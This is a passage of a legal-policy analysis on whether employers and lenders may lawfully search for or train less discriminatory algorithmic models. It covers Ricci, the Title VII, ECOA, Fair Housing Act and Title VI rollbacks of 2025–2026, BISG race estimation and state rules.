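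Kim defends some models of this kind. Suppose the strongest students in a smaller group mostly study engineering, while those in a larger group mostly study finance. A model without access to race may learn to favor finance degrees and so undervalue the smaller group. This error is real, but using race to correct it would mean giving the same degree different weight depending on the applicant's race. An employer would be safer measuring ability in a way that works for both subjects.

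Choosing between models and training with a penalty are the contested uses, and both sides of the argument rely on a case about firefighters.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose lieutenants and captains. The results were to govern promotions for two years, and many candidates studied for months at their own expense. The contractor that designed the exams took race into account by interviewing a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when it analysed the jobs and by putting two minority members on each three-person oral panel.

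All ten people eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies were white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain vacancies, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city's civil service board split 2–2 on whether to accept the results, so the city discarded them. Several firefighters who had passed sued.

The city said it was only trying to avoid a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled against it, 5–4, in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The majority held that a good motive did not change the fact that the city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white". An employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court took this standard from constitutional cases about governments that used race to remedy past discrimination.

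A large racial gap was not enough to meet the standard, because New Haven could have defended the exams at the later steps of a disparate-impact case. The exams were job related, and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative. One proposal would have reduced the weight of the written part from 60 to 30 percent, but no evidence showed that this would identify good officers equally well.

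The majority also wrote that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. It did not object to the contractor's precautions.

### The case that a search is lawful

Kim thinks critics such as Bent are wrong to ask whether affirmative-action law can excuse a race-aware search before they have shown that the search is discrimination. In her view, disparate treatment requires an adverse decision about a particular person because of race, and a bank that adopts one model instead of another applies the same rule to everyone. Black, Kim and colleagues, who propose a legal duty to search, distinguish *Students for Fair Admissions* on this ground. Harvard used race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants, whereas a developer who compares models makes no decision about any applicant.

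Kim cites recruitment cases in support. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool and then hired a woman. A man who had wanted the job sued. The Eighth Circuit held that having to compete against a larger number of qualified people was not a legal harm.

She also argues that applicants have no right to the model a company would otherwise have used, and that there may be no single such model. She cites research in which removing one person from the training data changed the predictions for up to 7 percent of people in some settings. If small, arbitrary choices can decide who gets a loan, a rejected applicant will struggle to show that concern about race caused the rejection.

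These arguments are not sufficient by themselves. If a bank has two equally accurate models and adopts the one with the larger racial gap because its managers want fewer Black customers, it commits disparate treatment, even though every applicant faces the same rule and nobody had a right to the other model. Kim agrees that choosing proxies in order to exclude a group is illegal, so her side must also explain why narrowing a gap is a different kind of purpose from widening one.

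The best argument that such a search is lawful comes from Title VII, which makes an employer liable for refusing to adopt an available less discriminatory alternative. Congress can hardly have meant to make adopting the alternative illegal too. But New Haven made a similar argument in *Ricci* and lost, so the answer depends on how broadly that decision applies.

### The case against

Bent argues that a person who tells a computer to limit the racial gap while picking good employees has a racial motive, unlike a person who only tells it to pick good employees. On this view, the instruction to limit the gap is race-based action, as New Haven's decision was.

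Bent also thinks a rejected applicant could prove the effect of the instruction. Suppose an employer's model fills 100 vacancies with 62 white and 38 Black applicants when the gap is limited, and with 70 white and 30 Black applicants when it isn't. The plaintiffs' expert could remove the limit, rerun the program and name the rejected white applicants who would have been hired. Kim's point that there is no single baseline is weak here because the program, data and random starting point are all fixed. It is stronger for a developer who trained a hundred models and had no reason to prefer any of them.

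Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warned that courts would probably treat methods of this kind as "algorithmic affirmative action", because the college admissions cases had come to require individual consideration and forbid fixed numerical weights for race. They and Bent wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions*, which strengthened the case against these methods by ending most uses of race in admissions. Chief Justice Roberts argued there that a preference for some applicants penalises others, and this reasoning could apply to any employer with a fixed number of vacancies.

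Black and colleagues reply that the decision concerned the Constitution, which does not bind private firms. But the Court also found that Harvard had violated Title VI, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII forbids discrimination in nearly the same words as it does.

The argument about fixed places is weaker in lending, because a bank can usually make more loans. If a bank replaces a model that approves 600 white and 400 Black applicants with one that approves 600 and 440, the gap narrows without loss to white applicants as a group. But the 600 white applicants may not all be the same people, and anyone approved only by the old model could still complain.

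Kim's argument about public bodies relies partly on a 2007 concurrence in which Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that school boards may draw attendance zones with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods in mind. The Supreme Court's forthcoming decision on Montgomery County's magnet schools may make such policies easier to challenge.

### Choosing a model before or after the results

Whether *Ricci* applies may depend on when an employer changes its model.

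| When the employer switches models | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Before launch, after testing both models on past applicants | The design stage in *Ricci*, where the Court allowed attention to race |
| After a year of use, for future applicants only | *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) |
| After the old model has scored this month's applicants, but before the employer makes any offers | The discarded results in *Ricci* |

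In the Buffalo case, the department revised its promotion exam and then passed over a white candidate, who sued. The Second Circuit ruled against him. Even if the city had changed the exam partly to get more racially balanced results, it had not taken the kind of action that *Ricci* forbids.

An employer that switches models after scoring its current applicants runs the greatest legal risk, because it has seen who would be selected and changed the rule because of their race. Kim reads *Ricci* as protecting people who had prepared for an announced test, and few people study for a résumé screener. On that reading, even a late switch might be lawful. But the *Ricci* majority also objected to the city's racial reason for acting, and applicants who had prepared for an online skills test would have a stronger claim. An employer can avoid this risk by using old records to choose its model before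 it scores any current applicants.

Bent's account of *Ricci* supports choosing between models in advance. He accepts that New Haven could have changed the weights of the written and oral parts before announcing the exam, if it had found that the new weights were equally valid and less likely to produce a disparity. He calls this change "race-aware but race-neutral" because the same weights would have applied to everyone. That description also fits a bank that tests two finished models on last year's applicants and adopts the one with the smaller disparity.

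Bent worries, though, that an employer that keeps rejecting models until one passes the four-fifths rule is close to using a quota. The number of models tried is a poor test of this, because the employer's motive is the same whether it tries two or two thousand. A better test is whether it would keep searching after the alternatives became worse at predicting performance. If so, it is pursuing racial balance for its own sake.

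### Where a disparity penalty differs

Kim is less confident about training with a penalty, calling the legality of automated methods for removing bias "quite uncertain", and Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Yet the difference between choosing a model and training one with a penalty can be small. A developer who trains thousands of models and keeps the one with the lowest sum of error and weighted gap in selection rates is minimising by trial and error what training with a penalty minimises directly.

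The main danger of a penalty is that the model may give weight to a variable only because it reveals race. Suppose attending a historically Black college does not help predict repayment once the model has an applicant's income and credit history. A model trained only to predict repayment would give it almost no weight. Training with a penalty might add 15 points for it, because that narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. The bonus would exist only because of race, even though the finished model does not use race as an input. If the cutoff is 650, a graduate of such a college who would otherwise score 640 would now get a loan, while a white or Black applicant with the same score who went elsewhere would not.

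Kim advises developers that their changes to a model are easier to defend if they can give a reason for each one, such as that a variable came from unreliable records, than if they aim for proportional results. In this example, a bank that uses a penalty could follow that advice by comparing each variable's weight with and without the penalty, and rejecting any model that raises applicants' scores for something unrelated to repayment.

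### If a court does find disparate treatment

An employer would then need a justification, and Bent doubts that many employers could meet the strong-basis standard. A model trained to predict job performance is probably job related, and he assumes that limiting the gap makes the model less accurate, so the limited model would not be an equally valid alternative.

That assumption is too strong, because the original model is seldom the most accurate one possible. If a search finds a model with the same error and a smaller gap, the employer has the evidence that New Haven lacked and could expect to lose an impact case if it kept the old model. The defence is much less certain when the alternative performs slightly worse, as Upstart's Model 2 did, because courts disagree about how close it must come to the original's performance. The defence also depends on a real threat of impact liability,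 which federal regulators have reduced.

Bent's preferred justification is affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half the places in a training scheme for Black workers, who made up 39 percent of the local labour force but 1.83 percent of the plant's skilled craftworkers. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a public employer consider sex when promoting a woman into a category of 238 skilled jobs, none of them held by a woman. Under these cases, a plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job, must not unnecessarily harm other workers, and must be temporary if it reserves a set number of places.

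Bent thinks a technology company with few women engineers could meet these conditions, but an employer without such an imbalance could not. He would extend the rule to employers whose tests show that an unconstrained model would probably produce a disparity that looks unlawful. No such extension exists yet, and the Supreme Court seems unlikely to create one because it has grown more hostile to racial preferences.

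If the search counts as discrimination, lenders have even less legal protection than employers, because *Weber* and *Johnson* interpret Title VII, which governs employment. The nearest equivalent in lending is a special-purpose credit programme, which may no longer select borrowers by race or sex. A lender's defence therefore depends on Kim's argument that choosing a model is not discrimination.

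### Estimating race from surname and address

Most lenders also lack the race data they would need for such a search. Mortgage applicants may state their race, but for most other loans Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask, except to test their own compliance. In an interview study of fair lending programmes, Black and colleagues found that lenders avoid collecting race data even when the law allows it, partly because regulators have accepted estimates instead.

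The usual method of estimating an applicant's race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black American is five times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. Multiplying 0.4 by 5 gives 2, and multiplying 0.6 by 1 gives 0.6, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 2 divided by 2.6, or 77 percent. If white Americans were instead five times as likely to live there, the chance for an applicant with the same surname would be 12 percent.

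Random errors in these estimates make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the method labels three-quarters of each group correctly. Then 55 percent of the people it labels white were approved, and 45 percent of those it labels Black. The measured gap is 10 points instead of 20, and the ratio of the two rates rises from 0.67 to 0.82, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

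The method's errors are not always random, however, because it uses addresses. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 Black applicants live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and the method labels all of them white. The current model approves 54 percent of those 300 and 34 percent of the other 700. An alternative approves 40 percent of each group. Each model approves 600 white applicants.

| | True gap | Gap using estimated race |
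|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20 points | 24.6 points |
| Alternative | 20 points | 15.4 points |

The bank would see a reduction of about 9 points and adopt the alternative, even though it would approve exactly as many Black applicants as before. A lender can guard against this error by checking its results on mortgage applicants who have stated their race, if it has enough of them. Estimating race does not avoid the legal problem, since the bank is still choosing a model because of its racial result.

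### What lenders say about the risk

Many lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed are more cautious than Kim. A lawyer at one lender said that people in the industry do not think they can use demographics directly in building a model, even to reduce discrimination. Someone at an outside firm said that regulators "haven't fully signed off on" many of the newer methods. This caution helps explain why so many lenders still rely on drop-one analysis.

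Some lenders go further. One searched a wide range of designs and used demographic data only to choose among the trained models. An engineer there said the legal and compliance staff were "happy with that level of arm's length". Another lender trained a second model to predict protected traits from the lending model's output, while training the lending model to make those predictions fail, which is much closer to training with a penalty. An engineer there called the method "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis".

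The common practice of hiding race data from the people who build models does little to resolve the legal dispute. If the testing team rejects a model because of its racial gap and asks for another, the lender has still made its choice for a racial reason, even if the builders never saw the data. Under Bent's theory, this is as risky as showing the builders the data, and under Kim's theory, the separation is unnecessary. Separating the teams does make it harder for a builder to use race secretly, but one engineer left a company partly because its testing team would barely talk to the builders.

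Black and colleagues call the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination claim "perceived" and side with Kim, but they did not set out to settle the law. A lawyer they interviewed said that doing tests the law does not require could create legal risk, presumably because a plaintiff could use a record of a disparity. Lenders who share that view have a reason to stop auditing their models once regulators stop asking for the results, even though courts are less likely to forbid auditing than any other use of race data.

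## Which laws still impose the test on lenders, employers and schools

A company that stops looking for less discriminatory models takes a legal risk only if someone can still hold it liable for a disparity, and since 2025 that has rarely been a federal agency. On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". HUD (2026), the federal housing department, repeats the order's reasoning in a proposal to repeal its own disparate-impact rules. The order claims that the disparate-impact test creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes. The case law does not support that claim. In *Adams v. City of Chicago*, both sides agreed that the promotion exam disadvantaged Black and Hispanic officers, and the officers still lost.

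An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot change a statute. Its effect on each law therefore depends on whether the test is in the statute or elsewhere. This matters most for the third step, where a less discriminatory alternative can defeat a practice that has been justified.

| Law | Decisions it covers | Where the third step appears | Who can sue over impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Jobs (race, sex and others) | The statute | Workers, applicants and federal agencies |
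| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Jobs (age 40 and over) | Nowhere | Workers and the EEOC; courts disagree about applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | Home loans | Case law and a HUD rule | Borrowers, housing groups and federal agencies |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All loans | Nowhere since July 2026; before that, official commentary | Borrowers, if judges reject the regulator's new reading |
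| Title VI | Federally funded schools | Agency rules and guidance, partly repealed | No private person |

### Hiring

Title VII is the most secure of these laws because Congress wrote all three steps of the test into it in 1991, so they will remain unless Congress repeals them or the courts strike them down.

The EEOC has stopped enforcing the test, however. In June 2025 the agency asked a court to dismiss its lawsuit against Sheetz, a chain of petrol stations and convenience shops. Sheetz's criminal-record checks had screened out 14.5 percent of Black applicants and about 8 percent of white ones. A rejected applicant asked to join the suit so that it could continue. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of the month, all pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone.

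Workers can still sue without the EEOC's help. They must first file a charge with the agency, and they have 90 days to sue once it notifies them that it has closed the charge. But they lose the benefit of its power to demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins, which matters a good deal when the evidence is a model and its training data. Title VII also gives disparate-impact plaintiffs back pay and court orders but no compensatory or punitive damages. A lawyer has little to gain from one rejected applicant's claim, so these cases usually need a large group, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

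### Home loans

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured on one. Its text does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Act in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). In that case, a Dallas non-profit group argued that the state had awarded too many low-income housing tax credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

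The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended discriminatory effects. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied partly on the Act's ban on practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, since those words describe a result rather than a motive. He also noted that nine appeals courts had accepted claims based on such effects when Congress amended the Act in 1988, and that Congress left those rulings in place.

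The decision requires plaintiffs to identify a policy that caused a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled against the Dallas group in 2016 because it had not done this.

Kennedy's opinion describes the third step briefly, and HUD's 2013 regulation sets it out in full. On 14 January 2026 HUD proposed to delete that regulation and leave the matter to the courts. As of early December, it did not appear to have issued a final rule. HUD argues that the repeal would change nobody's rights, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

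Repealing HUD's disparate-impact regulation would leave the claim itself mostly intact, because it rests on the Supreme Court's ruling, but could change who must prove what. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that the repeal may narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers to stable, affordable housing. In New York, Connecticut and Vermont, repeal could instead make such challenges easier. The Second Circuit used to make defendants prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and it moved that burden to plaintiffs in 2016 only because HUD's regulation did. If the regulation is repealed, borrowers in those states can argue that the burden returns to lenders.

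HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Borrowers and fair housing groups can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, which allows punitive damages but does not cover age discrimination. If a mortgage model penalises people for having graduated long ago, an older borrower with no proof of intent must rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

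### Other loans

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is the main federal law for car loans, credit cards, student loans and most personal loans. It never spelled out the three steps. From 1977 Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*, and from 1985 the official commentary described the third step. The commentary warned only that the Act "may" prohibit a practice with a disparate impact unless it served a legitimate purpose that the lender could not reasonably achieve as well "by means that are less disparate in their impact". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reproduces the wording.

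The CFPB deleted all of this in a rule it published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the bureau's main argument concerns the Act's wording. The Act forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. In the bureau's view, those words concern the lender's reasons and do not mention effects. Title VII, by contrast, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers. The bureau also argues that older versions of Regulation B relied on legislative history instead of the text.

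Consumer groups answer that "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs* when it condemned needless barriers to employment. This argument is weak because the phrase in *Griggs* is Chief Justice Burger's own, and the statute he was interpreting uses "because of".

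*Inclusive Communities* provides a better answer. The Fair Housing Act's section on lending makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any person" in a home loan because of race, and it has no "otherwise" clause either. The Court held that impact claims are available under that section too, citing a 1979 decision that had relied on a statute's history and purpose to read "discriminate" as covering effects. A judge who accepts the CFPB's reading will have to explain why nearly the same words allow the claim for a mortgage but not for a car loan. One possible explanation is that other provisions of the Fair Housing Act refer to effects, while no provision of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does.

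The history favours the consumer groups. The Senate committee that reported the 1976 version of the Act cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules at the time, adopted the effects test in January 1977. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other agencies jointly accepted that impact claims were available. Bills to restrict the Act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. Their failure is weak evidence, since most bills fail, but the bills do suggest that their sponsors thought the Act already covered effects. The 1977 version of Regulation B is stronger evidence because, unlike the new version, it was adopted soon after the Act passed and then kept. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to agencies, but it also described such readings as especially useful evidence of a statute's meaning.

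The CFPB also makes a constitutional argument, fearing that lenders will balance their approvals by race to avoid liability. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the bureau found no example of this in fifty years, and that impact reviews have led lenders to change ordinary policies, such as how they count untaxed income. Suppose one applicant earns $3,000 a month and keeps $2,500 after tax, while another receives $2,500 in untaxed disability benefits. A lender that compares their reported incomes will rate the second applicant lower, though both have the same money to spend. Correcting the comparison makes it more accurate without considering race. But a model trained with a disparity penalty can end up rewarding a variable only because it reveals race, and the bureau's concern is reasonable in that case.

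### What the new rule leaves open

The new commentary still forbids a neutral criterion that works as a proxy if the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected trait. A bank that chooses postcodes to exclude Black borrowers therefore remains liable, but the word "advantaging" could also make a bank liable for choosing variables to approve more of them. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in comments on the proposal that lenders might stop looking for policies with a disparate impact because the CFPB could treat the effort as disparate treatment.

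Borrowers can still sue under the Act, and judges can reject the bureau's interpretation. But lenders have a defence that commentators on the rule tend to overlook. The Act protects a creditor that conforms in good faith to an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a model it used after 21 July 2026 will surely invoke this defence. Plaintiffs could reply that a rule about what the Act covers does not direct lenders to do anything, so there is nothing to conform to. The defence does not protect lenders for decisions made before that date, because the official rule then recognised the effects test. Borrowers generally have five years to sue over those decisions.

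The rule also affects who applies. Regulation B used to forbid "acts or practices" that discourage people from applying because of a protected trait. It now covers only words and images, and encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another. Suppose an advertising model shows a loan offer to 9,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, 10 percent of each group apply, and the lender approves half of each group's applications. The lender makes 450 loans to white borrowers and 50 to Black borrowers, but a test of the lending model shows no disparity because the approval rates are equal. The bureau accepted that some groups "may be excluded from advertising campaigns". NCLC argues that plaintiffs could still challenge deliberate exclusion under the Fair Housing Act and older civil rights statutes.

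There will also be less evidence. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB issued another rule, summarised on its website, that removes prices and reasons for refusal from the data small-business lenders must report.

### The lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its suit in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The other plaintiffs include two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test their models and search for less discriminatory ones. They allege that they have already lost work because lenders are cutting back on this, which is some evidence that the searches depended on the regulation. The plaintiffs attack the bureau's procedure as well as its reading of the Act. They contend that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, skipped a required review of the effect on small businesses, and lacked a lawfully appointed director.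 They did not ask for a temporary order blocking the rule, so it took effect on schedule.

NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development groups, represented by the Legal Defense Fund and NCLC, sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second challenge. The same court blocked HUD's 2020 attempt to narrow its impact rule before the change could take effect.

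Winning would restore the old regulation, but a borrower would still have to persuade a court that the Act covers disparate impact, because judges owe no deference to either version. Restoring the old rule would also deprive lenders of the good-faith defence for future decisions and give a later administration something to enforce. The present administration does not intend to enforce it. In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

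The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against car dealers and other non-bank lenders, took the same position in August 2026. Like the CFPB, it reasons that "discriminate against" does not refer to effects, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed after earlier statistical cases against two car dealerships, Napleton and Passport, and a person formerly associated with a third. The vote was 2–0. In 2024 the commission's previous chair, Lina Khan, said that every court to consider the question had accepted impact claims under the Act. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, rejects that view (Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

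### Schools

Title VI, which covers nearly every American college, prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the impact test for schools came from regulations. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English, which she said disadvantaged people born abroad. The Supreme Court assumed that the regulations were valid but held, 5–4, that only the agencies that provide federal funding could enforce them, not private people through lawsuits.

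Agencies are now withdrawing their Title VI disparate-impact rules. The Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025. HUD has cited that repeal with approval in revising its own, and the Department of Health and Human Services has removed a ban on criteria that have the effect of discriminating, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports. Where another department's rule survives, a rejected applicant still cannot sue under it, and the executive order discourages the department from using it.

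A Black applicant whom a college's scoring model rejects because of a needlessly high test-score cutoff therefore has no federal disparate-impact claim. In *Sharif*, girls successfully challenged New York's use of the SAT to award scholarships. That challenge would probably fail today, because courts have applied *Sandoval* to Title IX, the similar law on sex discrimination in education. Any applicant can still sue over intentional discrimination, including discrimination carried out through a neutral rule, and the pending Montgomery County case will affect how hard that is to prove.

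### The states

States now do much of the enforcement that federal agencies used to do. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). New York's financial regulator reminded lenders on the day of the CFPB's rule that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law. In May, Maryland added a statutory ban on housing policies with discriminatory effects.

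American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules, but those rules differ in what they cover.

California has the most detailed rules on hiring software. Since October 2025 they have expressly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and defined a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected trait. Employers do not have to test for bias, but the quality of their testing and their response to the results are relevant evidence in a lawsuit, and they must keep the data for four years. This comes close to the duty to search that Black and colleagues propose. In housing, including home loans, California goes further and requires the defendant to prove that no feasible, less discriminatory alternative exists. Car loan borrowers, however,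 may have to rely on the Unruh Act, California's general law on discrimination by businesses, which mostly requires proof of intent.

New Jersey has the broadest rules. In December 2025 its civil rights agency adopted regulations that set out the impact test, including the third step, for employment, housing, lending and public accommodations. The regulations also address automated hiring tools. Under earlier state guidance, a company can be liable for a tool it bought from someone else.

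Massachusetts has no comparable code for algorithms. Its courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under state law in employment and housing, and in 2024 its attorney general advised companies that existing law covers discriminatory results from AI. In its settlement with the student lender Earnest, the state relied on the theory that violating the federal credit law also violates state consumer law. The CFPB's new reading of the federal law weakens that theory, so a future case would be safer relying on the state's own ban on credit discrimination.

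Some states also allow the kind of private suit that *Sandoval* barred under Title VI. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue public bodies in the state, including universities, over criteria that have a discriminatory effect. California allows similar suits seeking court orders against state-funded programmes.

Illinois has one of the few rules that mention postcodes. Since January 2026 employers there may not use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, or use "zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The second ban does not cover every use of postcodes, so an employer might argue that its model uses them to estimate commuting time. A coefficient-shift test using data on who leaves the job could check that claim, but a postcode variable that passed might still have an unlawful discriminatory effect.

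A flat ban has its own problem, because a company can replace the banned variable with a close substitute. Since 2020, Michigan has barred car insurers from setting prices by ZIP code, but they may still divide the state into other territories and can draw those along much the same lines.

The federal government may challenge state rules. Executive Order 14281 told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. Such a challenge would be difficult in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act preserves state laws that give applicants greater protection. The FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* states that it does not affect state law, but that complying with state law will not necessarily prevent the commission from taking action. A lender that changes its model to satisfy New Jersey could still have to explain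 to a federal agency why it took race into account.
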